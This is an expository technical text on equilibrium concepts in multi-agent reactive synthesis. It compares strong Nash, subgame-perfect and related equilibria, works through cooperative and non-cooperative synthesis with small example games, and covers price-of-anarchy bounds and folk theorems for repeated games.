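If the last receipt doesn't arrive, Alice can give the key to the third party before an agreed deadline. The third party then publishes the key with a confirmation that serves both sides as the missing proof. Alice is wronged if Bob eventually has proof of origin but she never gets proof of receipt. Bob is wronged if Alice eventually has proof of receipt but he never gets proof of origin. The third party is wronged if either of them is, so it won't join an attack on them. Brice and colleagues note that an earlier verification of this protocol checked conditions equivalent to an SSE, but required working out the possible coalitions by hand.

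Rationality can sometimes replace the third party. In a single exchange between two agents, no protocol is safe without a third party, because either agent can keep its item. In the repeated exchange between Alice, Bob and Charlie, each agent can act as the third party for the other two. Brice and colleagues model this exchange as a finite game played in rounds, and consider it reasonably safe because a rational agent would refuse to help an agent that had cheated.

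Two plays are enough to show that a protocol is unsafe. One follows the protocol, and in the other some players deviate so that none of them does worse but somebody else does. For parity objectives, checking a protocol is coNP-complete if one finite-state machine describes all the agents, and PSPACE-complete if each agent has its own. Finding an SSE with prescribed winners is PSPACE-complete for parity objectives and EXPTIME-complete if separate automata define the objectives. With a fixed number of players, checking a protocol takes polynomial time.

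Feinstein and Kupferman show that SSE and their form of resilience can require as much memory as SNE. They reuse the game in which player 1 organises a conspiracy, but let everyone except player 1 win at the exit. The conspirators now have nothing to gain, but they can help player 1 without making themselves worse off unless the referee remembers exactly who they were.

### Group stability after every history

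All the concepts so far assess deviations from the start of the game, so an equilibrium can depend on punishments that a group would later agree to abandon. Strong perfect equilibrium, which Ariel Rubinstein studied for repeated games in 1980, requires an SNE after every history, or in synthesis, after every history compatible with the controller.

It can reject a profile that is both subgame-perfect and an SNE. Suppose player 3 can stop the game or continue. If player 3 stops, everyone else wins, including the system. If player 3 continues, players 1 and 2 simultaneously choose A or B. All three environment players win if both choose B, and otherwise everyone loses.

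The suggested profile has player 3 stop, and players 1 and 2 choose A if the game continues. Player 3 is the only loser and can't gain alone, so the profile is an SNE. It is also subgame-perfect, because neither player 1 nor player 2 can win by switching to B alone. But if the game did continue, they could switch together and both win. Their threat to choose A fails once they can talk to each other, and player 3 then prefers to continue. Cooperative synthesis has a solution in this game under SNE and subgame-perfect equilibrium, but not under strong perfect equilibrium.

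There appears to be no published complexity result for synthesis with this concept. Cooperative synthesis is at least decidable for LTL objectives, because the method of Fisman and colleagues applies when their quantifier over histories is placed in front of the formula for strong Nash equilibrium.

### A system made of several agents

Kupferman and colleagues also use "coalition" to mean a side made up of several agents with their own objectives. In their coalition-versus-coalition setting, the system and the environment are both coalitions in this sense. The designer chooses one equilibrium concept for each side. These may be Nash equilibrium or dominant strategies, so the setting doesn't by itself allow groups to deviate.

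The cooperative problem is to find a profile in which neither side's agents have a reason to deviate while the other side's strategies stay fixed. The non-cooperative problem is to find strategies for the system's agents that remain in equilibrium whenever the environment is in equilibrium. Neither definition requires the system's agents to achieve their objectives, so a designer who wants them to must add that condition. With Nash equilibrium on both sides, the system's agents could all lose, as long as none could win by deviating alone.

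In their example, one agent of a cash machine handles withdrawals and another can signal a failure, after which withdrawals must stop forever. Two customers each want to withdraw infinitely often. The second agent signals a failure only if one customer makes a request during the other's withdrawal. Both system agents have dominant strategies. The customers don't, because either can prevent the other from achieving its objective by making an overlapping request, but they can reach a Nash equilibrium by taking turns. Both system agents achieve their objectives in every Nash equilibrium of the customers.

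Kupferman and colleagues state that both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL objectives, although the non-cooperative upper bound again depends on the miscount.

| Concept | Who may deviate | What counts against the profile | What outsiders do | Known complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Nash | Any group | Every member gains | Keep their strategies | PSPACE-complete (cooperative, Büchi and co-Büchi) |
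| Coalition-proof | Groups whose agreement is self-enforcing | Every member gains | Keep their strategies | Same as strong Nash for win-or-lose objectives |
| Core | Any group | Every member is sure to gain | React in any way | 2EXPTIME-complete (verification, LTL) |
| Strong core | Any group | Every member gains despite credible reactions | React, but original winners must still win | In 3EXPTIME (verification, LTL) |
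| Robust | Up to k players for gains, up to t for harm | One member gains, or an outsider is harmed | Keep their strategies | PSPACE-complete (existence, average payoffs, deterministic strategies) |
| Strong secure | Any group | An outsider is harmed and no member is; nobody has to gain | Keep their strategies | PSPACE-complete (existence, parity) |
| Strong perfect | Any group, after any history | Every member gains | Keep their strategies | No published result; cooperative LTL case decidable |
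| Coalition versus coalition | Depends on the concept chosen for each side | Depends on the concept chosen for each side | Keep their strategies | 2EXPTIME-complete (cooperative, LTL) |

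## How the choice of concept changes which controllers are accepted

A stricter equilibrium concept leaves fewer equilibria. In cooperative synthesis, the designer chooses which equilibrium to suggest, so having fewer options means fewer controllers are accepted. Non-cooperative synthesis accepts more controllers under a stricter concept, because the environment chooses the equilibrium and the controller must meet its specification in every one.

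### The inclusions

For a controller σ₀, let NE(σ₀), SPE(σ₀) and SNE(σ₀) be the sets of environment responses (σ₁, …, σₙ) that form a 0-fixed Nash, subgame-perfect or strong Nash equilibrium with it. For every controller,

SPE(σ₀) ⊆ NE(σ₀) and SNE(σ₀) ⊆ NE(σ₀).

The first inclusion holds because the initial vertex is itself a history, and the second because a single loser is also a group.

Neither SPE(σ₀) nor SNE(σ₀) contains the other in general. Subgame perfection rules out profitable deviations by a single player after every history, while strong Nash equilibrium rules out profitable deviations by any group of players, but only from the start of the game. In the example below, one profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium but not a strong Nash equilibrium, and another is a strong Nash equilibrium but not subgame-perfect.

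The inclusions hold only within a single game. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) notes that a subgame-perfect outcome of a sequential game need not be a Nash equilibrium when the players move simultaneously. Suppose player 1 chooses heads or tails, and player 2 sees that choice before making their own. Player 2 wins if the choices match; otherwise player 1 wins. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 2 always matches, so the outcome may be heads and heads. If both choose simultaneously, this is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would switch to tails. A designer who simplifies a model by letting players take turns may therefore change which controllers are accepted.

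### Why the order reverses

Let W(σ₀) be the set of responses to σ₀ with which the system wins. For an equilibrium concept γ,

- cooperative synthesis accepts σ₀ if at least one response in γ(σ₀) is in W(σ₀);
- non-cooperative synthesis accepts σ₀ if every response in γ(σ₀) is in W(σ₀).

Suppose δ is a stricter concept than γ, so that δ(σ₀) ⊆ γ(σ₀). Cooperative synthesis accepts under γ every controller that it accepts under δ, because a response in δ(σ₀) with which the system wins is also in γ(σ₀). Non-cooperative synthesis accepts under δ every controller that it accepts under γ, because if the system wins with every response in γ(σ₀), it also wins with every response in δ(σ₀).

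The reversal is also visible in the Strategy Logic formulas. A stricter concept makes it harder to satisfy the cooperative condition, "the profile is an equilibrium and the system wins", and easier to satisfy the non-cooperative condition, "the profile is not an equilibrium or the system wins".

*Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) extends the logic to objectives that a play can satisfy to a degree between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" turns a value v into 1−v. A profile that the stricter concept excludes gets the value 0 in the cooperative formula, where the designer maximizes, and 1 in the non-cooperative formula, where the environment minimizes. Excluding profiles can therefore only lower the cooperative value and raise the non-cooperative one.

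At one extreme, where every profile counts as an equilibrium, non-cooperative synthesis is ordinary synthesis against a hostile environment, and cooperative synthesis needs only one play on which the system wins. At the other extreme, where no profile counts as an equilibrium, cooperative synthesis accepts no controller, and non-cooperative synthesis accepts every controller unless the definition also requires an equilibrium to exist.

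### One game, three labellings

The following game shows the reversal with only two decisions. Once the controller is fixed, player 1 either sends the token to the end point s or passes it to player 2, who sends it to x or y. The token stays at whichever end point it reaches. We compare three ways of deciding who wins where:

| Labelling | Winners at s | Winners at x | Winners at y |
|---|---|---|---|
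| A | nobody | players 1 and 2 | nobody |
| B | nobody | players 1 and 2 | player 2 |
| C | player 2 | players 1 and 2 | nobody |

First suppose that the system wins only at s. Cooperative synthesis then asks whether some equilibrium ends at s.

The only profile that could be such an equilibrium is the one where player 1 goes to s and player 2 threatens to choose y. If player 2 would choose x instead, player 1 would pass and win. This profile is a Nash equilibrium under all three labellings. Player 1 loses at s but would also lose at y, and player 2 never gets the token, so it can't change the outcome alone.

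The stricter concepts accept this profile in some cases only:

- **Labelling A:** Player 2's threat isn't credible, because player 2 would lose at y and win at x. The profile is therefore not subgame-perfect. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium either, because players 1 and 2 both lose at s and can go to x together, where both win.
- **Labelling B:** Player 2 also wins at y, so it loses nothing by carrying out the threat, and the profile is subgame-perfect. Players 1 and 2 still both gain by going to x together, so it is not a strong Nash equilibrium.
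- **Labelling C:** Player 2 loses at y, so the threat isn't credible and the profile is not subgame-perfect. But player 2 already wins at s and gains nothing by joining a deviation. Player 1 can't reach x alone, so the profile is a strong Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose instead that the system wins everywhere except at s. Non-cooperative synthesis asks whether every equilibrium avoids s. This is true exactly when no equilibrium ends there, so each answer is the opposite of the one before:

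| Question | Labelling | Nash | Subgame-perfect | Strong Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does some equilibrium end at s? | A | yes | no | no |
| | B | yes | yes | no |
| | C | yes | no | yes |
| Does every equilibrium avoid s? | A | no | yes | yes |
| | B | no | no | yes |
| | C | no | yes | no |

Under every labelling, the profile in which player 1 passes and player 2 chooses x is an equilibrium of all three kinds, since both players win. So none of the "yes" answers in the lower half holds merely because there are no equilibria.

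Suppose the system now has a choice. It moves first and sends the token to a copy of the game with labelling A, B or C, so it has three controllers, one for each labelling. If the system wins only at s, cooperative synthesis accepts all three under Nash equilibrium, only B under subgame-perfect equilibrium and only C under strong Nash equilibrium. If the system wins everywhere except at s, non-cooperative synthesis accepts none of them under Nash equilibrium, A and C under subgame-perfect equilibrium, and A and B under strong Nash equilibrium.

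### Cautious when suggesting, optimistic when guarding

A strict concept is the cautious choice for a designer who suggests an equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium doesn't rely on players carrying out threats against their own interest, and a strong Nash equilibrium doesn't rely on players failing to coordinate. As *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* points out, the controller may still fail if other components change their behaviour while meeting their own specifications.

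For a designer who must guard against every equilibrium, a strict concept is optimistic, because the controller need not be prepared for the behaviours the concept excludes. Accepting the controller under labelling B because of strong Nash equilibrium means assuming that players 1 and 2 will agree to go to x. If they can't communicate, they may stay at s, and the system loses. Accepting it under labelling C because of subgame perfection means assuming that player 2 would choose x if it got the token, and that player 1 expects this. This assumption seems safer because it needs no agreement, but it fails if player 2 is a program with a fixed rule to choose y.

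In non-cooperative synthesis, Nash equilibrium is the safest of the three concepts when the designer does not know which one fits the environment. Checking a controller under both stricter concepts, subgame-perfect and strong Nash equilibrium, does not replace checking it under Nash equilibrium. The controller under labelling A passes both stricter checks, but the system loses in a Nash equilibrium that neither check covers.

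In cooperative synthesis, the designer would want one suggestion that is both subgame-perfect and a strong Nash equilibrium. Finding one of each doesn't guarantee that such a suggestion exists. Suppose player 3, who loses everywhere, first sends the token either to a copy of the game with labelling B or to a copy with labelling C, and the system wins only at s. There is a subgame-perfect equilibrium that ends at s in copy B and a strong Nash equilibrium that ends at s in copy C. But no equilibrium that ends at s is both, because players 1 and 2 would leave s together in copy B, and player 2's threat isn't credible in copy C.

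Even Nash equilibrium assumes that the players reach some equilibrium. Suppose two vehicles simultaneously choose the left or right side of a road, and the vehicles and the system all win if the two sides match. If the sides differ, either vehicle could win by switching, so the system wins in every Nash equilibrium. Non-cooperative synthesis therefore accepts the controller under all three concepts. But the vehicles may still crash if one expects both to keep left and the other expects both to keep right.

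Brenguier and colleagues show that this is a general weakness of Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium, because strategies from two different equilibria need not form an equilibrium when combined. Their alternative, assume-admissible synthesis, requires less coordination. It assumes only that no player uses a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

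### Existential and universal rules

Brenguier and colleagues call cooperative synthesis the existential rule, RS∃(γ), and non-cooperative synthesis the universal rule, RS∀(γ). Their comparison contains the reversal for subgame-perfect equilibrium:

RS∃(SPE) ⇒ RS∃(NE), but RS∀(NE) ⇒ RS∀(SPE).

An arrow means that if the rule on the left has a solution, so does the rule on the right, though not necessarily with the same profile. For these two arrows, the argument with sets shows that the same controller works for both rules, and in the existential case the same suggestion does too.

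Their universal rule also requires at least one equilibrium. The inclusion SPE(σ₀) ⊆ NE(σ₀) is therefore not quite enough for the second arrow, since a controller could have Nash responses but no subgame-perfect ones. In turn-based games with the objectives used here, Ummels's existence theorem rules this out. And if at least one equilibrium exists and the system wins in all of them, it wins in at least one. Together, these facts give a chain:

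RS∀(NE) ⇒ RS∀(SPE) ⇒ RS∃(SPE) ⇒ RS∃(NE).

Nash equilibrium is at both ends of the chain because it gives the hardest non-cooperative problem and the easiest cooperative one. Strong Nash equilibrium can replace subgame-perfect equilibrium in the chain if at least one strong Nash equilibrium exists under the controller.

Brenguier and colleagues also prove RS∃(Dom) ⇒ RS∃(SPE), where Dom stands for dominant strategies. Here the suggested profile may have to change, because a profile of dominant strategies need not be subgame-perfect. A dominant strategy can prescribe senseless moves after histories that the player itself would never allow.

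We can turn a profile of dominant strategies into a subgame-perfect equilibrium by keeping its outcome and having the players switch to a subgame-perfect equilibrium after any departure from that outcome. Nobody gains by departing, because a player who loses with a dominant strategy can't win by departing, however the others react. If it could, another strategy would win against some behaviour of the others where its own strategy loses, so its own strategy would not be dominant.

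Under the universal rules, a controller that works against dominant strategies may fail against equilibria. In a game based on their counterexample, player 1 can go right, where player 1 and the system both win, or left, where player 2 chooses between a and b. Player 2 wins everywhere. Player 1 loses at a and wins at b, and the system loses at b. Going right is player 1's only dominant strategy, because it wins whatever player 2 does, so the system wins whenever the environment uses dominant strategies.

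But if player 1 goes left and player 2 chooses b, both environment players win and neither has a reason to deviate. This is a Nash equilibrium, and also subgame-perfect and strong Nash, but the system loses. The two stronger concepts exclude only equilibria in which some environment player loses, either in the play itself or after some other history, so they still allow a play in which every environment player wins and the system loses.

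None of the three concepts restricts the controller's own threats, either. Brenguier and colleagues describe a scheduler that must run each of two tasks on time after it is requested, and never both at once. The environment is a device driver whose objective is to request both tasks infinitely often, without repeating a request before the scheduler grants it. One controller prescribes an exact sequence of requests, grants them as long as the driver follows the sequence, and stops scheduling forever if the driver deviates.

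The driver can win only by following the sequence exactly, so the controller passes both the existential and the universal rule under Nash equilibrium, subgame-perfect equilibrium and dominant strategies. It also passes under strong Nash equilibrium, because the environment has only one player. Brenguier and colleagues object that such a solution makes little sense for a device driver, which would have to know the sequence in advance.

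### The best and the worst equilibrium

Economists and computer scientists use two ratios to measure how much a group loses when its members pursue their own goals. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, such as the total payoff of all players, and OPT is the highest value that any profile achieves. Then

price of stability = OPT / (value of the best equilibrium),

price of anarchy = OPT / (value of the worst equilibrium).

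Almagor and colleagues link the price of stability to cooperative synthesis and the price of anarchy to non-cooperative synthesis. The link is most direct when the utility is the system's own payoff.

A stricter concept γ can exclude the best Nash equilibrium, the worst one, or both. If at least one equilibrium remains,

stability(NE) ≤ stability(γ) ≤ anarchy(γ) ≤ anarchy(NE).

A stricter equilibrium concept cannot improve the best case or worsen the worst case, so the range between them shrinks or stays the same.

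The effect can be large in cost-sharing games. Suppose each of n companies needs either a cable that costs n or one that costs 1, and the users of each cable split its cost equally. If all use the expensive cable, each pays 1. A company that switched alone would also pay 1, the full cost of the cheap cable, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though it costs n times as much as necessary. It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because if all switched together, each would pay only 1/n.

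Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2013), in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*, review the general bounds for such games. With n players, the price of anarchy can be as high as n, while the price of stability and the price of anarchy over strong Nash equilibria are both at most Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 100 players, considering only strong Nash equilibria lowers the worst-case bound from 100 to about 5.2.

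Bachrach and colleagues also study a broad class of games in which a player's participation never lowers the total payoff and each player receives at least what it adds to that total. They prove that the price of anarchy in these games is at most 2 over strong Nash equilibria, while over Nash equilibria it can be as high as the number of players. Bachrach and colleagues consider the worst Nash equilibrium too pessimistic a prediction when players can cooperate, and the best one potentially too optimistic. But strong Nash equilibria may not exist, even in small cost-sharing games.

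The range doesn't always shrink. In an example from Almagor and colleagues, each of k players sets one variable to true or false. Players 1 to k−1 each win if their own variable is true and player k's is false. Player k wins if its own variable is true or if all the other players' variables are true. A win by player k is worth a small amount ε, and wins by the other players are worth 1−ε in total.

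If player k chooses false and the others choose true, everyone wins and the total is 1. If player k chooses true and the others choose false, only player k wins and the total is ε. Both profiles are Nash equilibria, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 1/ε, which can be arbitrarily large. Almagor and colleagues conclude that the system's payoff can be lower in non-cooperative synthesis than in cooperative synthesis by an arbitrarily large factor.

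Neither stricter concept improves the worst case here. The bad profile is subgame-perfect because nothing after the first step affects the outcome. It is also a strong Nash equilibrium because the losers cannot win without player k's help, and player k already wins.

When a published comparison involves subgame-perfect and Nash equilibria, one has to check whether both belong to the same game. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy and Stability* (2020) uses the sequential price of anarchy and the sequential price of stability, which measure the worst and best subgame-perfect equilibria of a sequential game. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* studies subgame-perfect equilibria in sequential games but Nash equilibria in simultaneous ones. The inequality above doesn't apply to such a comparison, because the games differ.

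When the designer controls the system, OPT can also be chosen in two ways. Almagor and colleagues' "uncontrollable" prices compare an equilibrium with the best outcome under any controller, whereas their "controllable" prices compare it with the best outcome under the same controller. If a controller makes every outcome equally bad but still positive in value, its controllable price is 1, the lowest possible. The controllable price therefore measures how much is lost to self-interest under a given controller, not how good that controller is.

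## When a Nash solution remains a solution

Suppose a designer has solved a synthesis problem under Nash equilibrium and then learns that the environment players ignore non-credible threats or can form groups. A controller that solves the non-cooperative problem remains a solution, although under strong Nash equilibrium there may be no equilibria left. A cooperative solution may fail, because the stricter concept may exclude the suggested equilibrium.

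Unless stated otherwise, the games below are turn-based and the players have parity or reachability objectives.

### Keeping the profile or only the outcome

A cooperative solution can remain a solution under a stricter equilibrium concept in two ways. The suggested profile may already satisfy the stricter concept. Otherwise, another profile with the same outcome may satisfy it. The designer then has to change what the players would do in situations that are not supposed to arise, but the play stays the same, so the system still wins.

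Fisman and colleagues point out that the two peers are in a Nash equilibrium if both play tit for tat, but this is not a subgame-perfect response by player 1. Suppose player 1 fails to upload twice in a row. From then on, each peer copies the other's refusal, and neither ever uploads again. Player 1 loses, but if it uploaded again, the controller would copy it and player 1 would win. If the designer instead suggests that player 1 upload and download at every step whatever has happened, the outcome is the same as when both play tit for tat, and the profile is subgame-perfect.

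We can try the same repair in any game. Given a Nash solution with controller σ₀ and outcome ρ, we keep both, but whenever an environment player leaves ρ, the environment players switch to a subgame-perfect response to σ₀ in the subgame that begins there. Such a response exists by Ummels's theorem. No environment player can then gain by deviating after a history that has left ρ, so the repaired profile is subgame-perfect unless a player who loses on ρ could win by leaving it.

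If the controller may change too, there is an exact test for parity objectives. A play is the outcome of a 0-fixed subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) exactly when it respects the final labels from Brice's negotiation function. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) describes a similar test for reachability games with costs, which compares a play with one labelling for Nash equilibrium and another for SPE. The four conditions below are easier to check but only sufficient.

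### Every environment player wins

> If every environment player wins ρ, then some profile with the same controller has outcome ρ and is both a 0-fixed SPE and a 0-fixed strong Nash equilibrium (SNE).

The repaired profile is subgame-perfect because no environment player loses ρ. It is also a strong Nash equilibrium (SNE), because only losing players can form a deviating group. The original profile was already an SNE, so the repair is needed only for subgame perfection.

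The proof also works if some environment players lose, as long as they never get the token on ρ. Such players can't leave ρ, alone or in a group, without help from someone who does get the token, and everyone who gets it already wins.

In the non-cooperative problem, suppose a controller allows a play in which the system loses but every environment player who gets the token wins. That play is an equilibrium outcome under all three concepts, so the controller fails under all of them.

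### There is only one environment player

With one environment player, each controller's equilibrium outcomes are the same under all three concepts. The choice of concept therefore does not change which controllers solve the cooperative or the non-cooperative synthesis problem.

Once the controller is fixed, player 1 effectively chooses among the plays compatible with it. In a Nash equilibrium, player 1 either wins or has no winning play to choose. Strong Nash equilibrium requires the same, because player 1 is the only player who can deviate.

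To obtain subgame perfection, we keep the outcome ρ and change what player 1 does elsewhere. Whenever the play is off ρ, player 1 chooses a winning continuation, if there is one, and follows it. If there is none, player 1 cannot gain by deviating. On ρ, player 1 either already wins or has no winning play, so the new profile is subgame-perfect.

This argument doesn't depend on the type of objective or on whether the players take turns, so it also covers the network of two peers, who move simultaneously and have LTL objectives. Tit for tat, which is correct in both modes under Nash equilibrium, is also correct in both under the stricter concepts. The controller that never uploads still solves only the cooperative problem.

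### At most one environment player loses

> If at most one environment player loses in the outcome of a profile, the profile is a 0-fixed Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a 0-fixed strong Nash equilibrium.

If a Nash equilibrium has exactly one loser, the same strategy profile is also a strong Nash equilibrium. Only losers can form a deviating group, so the only possible group is that one player, whose deviations Nash equilibrium already covers. With two losers, the pair must also be checked, and with m losers there are 2ᵐ−1 possible groups in total, including single losers.

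The condition can also settle the non-cooperative problem. Suppose two clients compete for a resource that one of them always gets. Every play then has at most one loser in the environment, so a controller is correct under Nash equilibrium exactly when it is correct under strong Nash equilibrium.

Having only one loser doesn't guarantee subgame perfection, because another player may have threatened that loser with a punishment that is not credible.

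### The controller can punish alone

> Let ρ be a play that the system wins. Suppose that whenever an environment player who loses ρ can deviate from it, the system has a strategy from the vertex reached by the deviation that makes this player lose whatever the environment players do. Then ρ is the outcome of a profile that is both a 0-fixed SPE and a 0-fixed SNE.

The controller follows ρ until a loser deviates, then plays the strategy that makes that loser fail. This controller may therefore differ from the one in the original Nash solution. The environment players also follow ρ and, after any deviation, switch to a subgame-perfect response to the new controller.

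The profile is subgame-perfect because a loser who leaves ρ still loses. It is also an SNE. If a group of losers deviates and the outcome changes, some member was the first to leave ρ. In a turn-based game everyone can see who it was, and the controller makes that member lose even if all the others help. So at least one member of the group doesn't gain.

Unlike the other environment players, the controller always carries out its threats and can't be an accomplice.

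The words "whatever all the others do" are needed to cover deviations by groups. In Feinstein and Kupferman's theorem on memoryless Nash solutions, the system also does all the punishing, but it can rely on the other environment players to keep their suggested strategies. In their game with vertices a, b and c, the system has no choices, so it cannot stop players 1 and 2 from deviating together.

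Solutions in which the controller punishes alone are also easier to find than strong Nash solutions in general. The path search for Nash equilibrium still works, except that the controller plays alone against everyone else in the two-player game for each loser. This search is in NP for parity objectives, whereas cooperative synthesis under strong Nash equilibrium is PSPACE-complete even for Büchi objectives.

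Tit for tat doesn't punish in this way, because player 1 can stop uploading for a while, start again and still win. This isn't a problem when player 1 wins in the suggested outcome, because there is then no losing player to deter. The controller that never uploads does punish on its own, so the suggestion that player 1 upload forever and receive nothing is stable under all three concepts.

The file-sharing game with two environment players is similar, because the system grants all the downloads. The system's controller can stop granting downloads forever as soon as a player departs from the suggested play. Both players then lose whatever they do, so any behaviour after the departure is an equilibrium of all three kinds. Every play that the system wins is therefore a possible outcome under all three concepts, even though the players move simultaneously. In other simultaneous games, it may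 be unclear whom to punish, or there may be no subgame-perfect response.

### The conditions in the example with s, x and y

In the game with three labellings, the Nash profile that ends at s relies on player 2's threat to choose y if player 1 passes the token. The system has no further moves. The table shows which conditions this profile satisfies and whether it remains a solution.

| | Labelling A | Labelling B | Labelling C |
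|---|---|---|---|
| Every environment player wins | no, both lose | no, both lose | no, player 1 loses |
| Only one environment player | no | no | no |
| At most one of them loses | no | no | yes |
| Controller can punish alone | no | no | no |
| Subgame-perfect | no | yes | no |
| Strong Nash | no | no | yes |

The controller can't punish player 1 on its own because player 2 could choose x, where player 1 wins. Under labelling C, the profile is a strong Nash equilibrium because player 1 is the only loser. Under labelling B, the profile meets none of the conditions but is still subgame-perfect, because player 2's threat is credible without the controller's help.

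If player 2's vertex belonged to the system, the controller could choose y. Player 1 loses at y under every labelling, so s would remain an equilibrium outcome under both stricter concepts in all three cases.

### Sink games: from every Nash equilibrium to one strong Nash equilibrium

Feinstein and Kupferman prove a different kind of correspondence, between non-cooperative synthesis under Nash equilibrium and cooperative synthesis under SNE. The game graph stays the same, but the objectives change.

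A sink is a vertex that the token can never leave. In a sink game, the only cycles are at sinks, so every play ends at one, and each player's objective is a set of sinks. Write α₀ for the sinks where the system wins and αᵢ for those where player i wins. Feinstein and Kupferman call a sink game special if

- player 1 wins at every sink;
- the system wins exactly at the sinks where all of players 2 to n win;
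- each of players 2 to n can move the token to a sink in α₀ from any vertex it owns.

Players 2 to n can therefore end the game with a win for everyone whenever they have the token. In the changed game, the system keeps its objective α₀, but each environment player i wins only at the sinks in αᵢ that are not in α₀, so the environment players lose whenever the system wins.

A controller solves the non-cooperative problem under Nash equilibrium in a special sink game exactly when the controller is part of a cooperative solution under strong Nash equilibrium in the changed game.

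Feinstein and Kupferman prove the equivalence by showing that, in each game, a controller works exactly when no trap is compatible with it. A trap is a play that ends at a sink outside α₀ where every environment player who owns a vertex on the play wins under the original objectives.

In the original game, suppose first that a trap is compatible with the controller. If the environment players follow it, those who get the token win, and the others cannot change the outcome alone. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the system loses, so the controller fails. Conversely, suppose that no trap is compatible with the controller but the system loses in some Nash equilibrium. The outcome isn't a trap, so some player who owns a vertex on it loses. This can't be player 1, who wins everywhere. Any other player could have moved the token to α₀ and won, which contradicts the assumption that the profile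 is an equilibrium.

In the changed game, suppose again that a trap is compatible with the controller. In any cooperative solution the system wins, so all the environment players lose. But those who own a vertex on the trap could follow it together, and then they would all win, so the solution isn't an SNE. (If no environment player gets the token on the trap, the controller produces it whatever they do, and the system loses.)

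Now suppose that no trap is compatible with the controller. Let the suggested profile have players 2 to n always move the token to α₀, and let player 1 use any strategy. If one of players 2 to n gets the token, the play ends in α₀. If none of them does, player 1 is the only environment player who can have moved, so the play would be a trap unless it ended in α₀. The play therefore ends in α₀ in both cases, and the system wins.

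This profile is also an SNE. If a group could deviate so that all its members won, the new play would end outside α₀. Every player from 2 to n who got the token on that play would belong to the group, since an outsider would have sent the token to α₀. These players would all win, and player 1 wins everywhere under the original objectives, so the new play would be a trap.

The game that encodes a formula with alternating quantifiers belongs to this class because player B always wins and the players for the literals can stop the game with a win for everyone. The PSPACE-hardness of the non-cooperative Nash problem therefore carries over to cooperative synthesis under SNE.

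Traps also give a lower bound for non-cooperative synthesis under SNE. In the original game, everyone who gets the token on a trap wins, so by the argument above, the trap is an equilibrium outcome under all three concepts. A controller that fails under Nash equilibrium in a special sink game therefore fails under SPE and SNE too. The converse holds because every SPE and every SNE is a Nash equilibrium, so the three non-cooperative problems have the same solutions in special sink games. Since the problem is PSPACE-hard under Nash equilibrium, it is also PSPACE-hard under SNE.

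But the class is narrow, and the correspondence can fail if even one player lacks an exit to α₀. In one example, player 1 and the system have no moves. Player 2 can move the token to e, where everyone wins, or to player 3, who chooses between s and t. Players 1 and 2 win at s, and only player 1 wins at t.

In the original game, player 2 can pass the token and player 3 can choose s. This is a Nash equilibrium because player 3 would also lose at t. The system loses, so the non-cooperative problem has no solution. In the changed game, player 2 wins only at s and player 3 never wins. Player 2 can be advised to move to e, and player 3 to choose t if it gets the token. This is an SNE in which the system wins, because player 2 can't reach s alone and player 3 never gains by helping.

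### Infinitely repeated games

In economics, the best-known results on when Nash outcomes remain equilibrium outcomes under stronger concepts are the folk theorems. They concern games in which the same players repeat a stage game forever. In each round, the players choose actions simultaneously, knowing all past actions, and receive numerical payoffs. In the simplest version, a player's overall payoff is the long-run average of its payoffs in each round, so no finite number of rounds affects it.

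A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. Feasible payoffs are those that the players can achieve on average by varying their actions over time. By the folk theorem for Nash equilibrium, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible ones that give every player at least its minimax payoff. *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1992) calls this theorem the cornerstone of the theory. The proof resembles the test for Nash outcomes in graph games: the players follow an agreed play, and if one deviates, the others hold it to its minimax payoff forever.

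Punishing someone forever may hurt the punishers too, so the threat may not be credible. But Aumann and Shapley, and also Rubinstein, proved in 1976 that SPE allows exactly the same payoffs as Nash equilibrium. In Sorin's sketch of the proof, the players punish a deviator only until its average payoff is close to the agreed one again, then return to the agreed play. A finite punishment does not change the punishers' long-run averages, so they have no reason to refuse to carry it out.

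This proof doesn't carry over to graph games, even though parity objectives also don't depend on what happens in any finite number of steps. A repeated game offers the same choices in every round, but a player who leaves the agreed play on a graph may move the token to a region from which it can never return. In the game with the goal, for example, punishment can't be temporary because the token stays in the dead end forever.

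The result also needs further assumptions when players care more about the present than the future. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a player's average payoff is

(1−δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …),

where gₜ is its payoff in round t. Punishing now has a real cost, so the punishers need a reward later. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that for sufficiently patient players, SPE still allows every feasible payoff above the minimax levels if there are only two players. With more players, they assume that the set of feasible payoffs has full dimension, meaning one dimension for each player. This makes it possible to reward punishers without also rewarding the deviator. According to Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, Abreu, Dutta and Smith later showed that it is enough if no two players have equivalent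 payoff functions.

An example by Fudenberg and Maskin, which Sorin also gives, shows what can go wrong. Three players each choose one of two options. All get 1 if their choices agree, and otherwise all get 0. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so Nash equilibrium allows average payoffs arbitrarily close to 0 if the players are patient. But however the players randomise, at least one of them can get 1/4 in the current round by choosing its best reply. If w is the worst payoff in any SPE, then

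w ≥ (1−δ)/4 + δw,

and therefore w ≥ 1/4. Since the three always receive the same payoff, they can't punish one player without punishing themselves equally.

A simpler theorem by James Friedman needs no condition on dimensions and covers payoffs that are better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. After any deviation, the players switch to that equilibrium forever. This threat is credible because repeating the stage-game equilibrium is itself an equilibrium. The repair for graph games uses the same idea. *Nash and perfect equilibria of discounted repeated games* (1990) also gives conditions under which Nash equilibrium and SPE allow the same payoffs for every discount factor above some threshold below 1.

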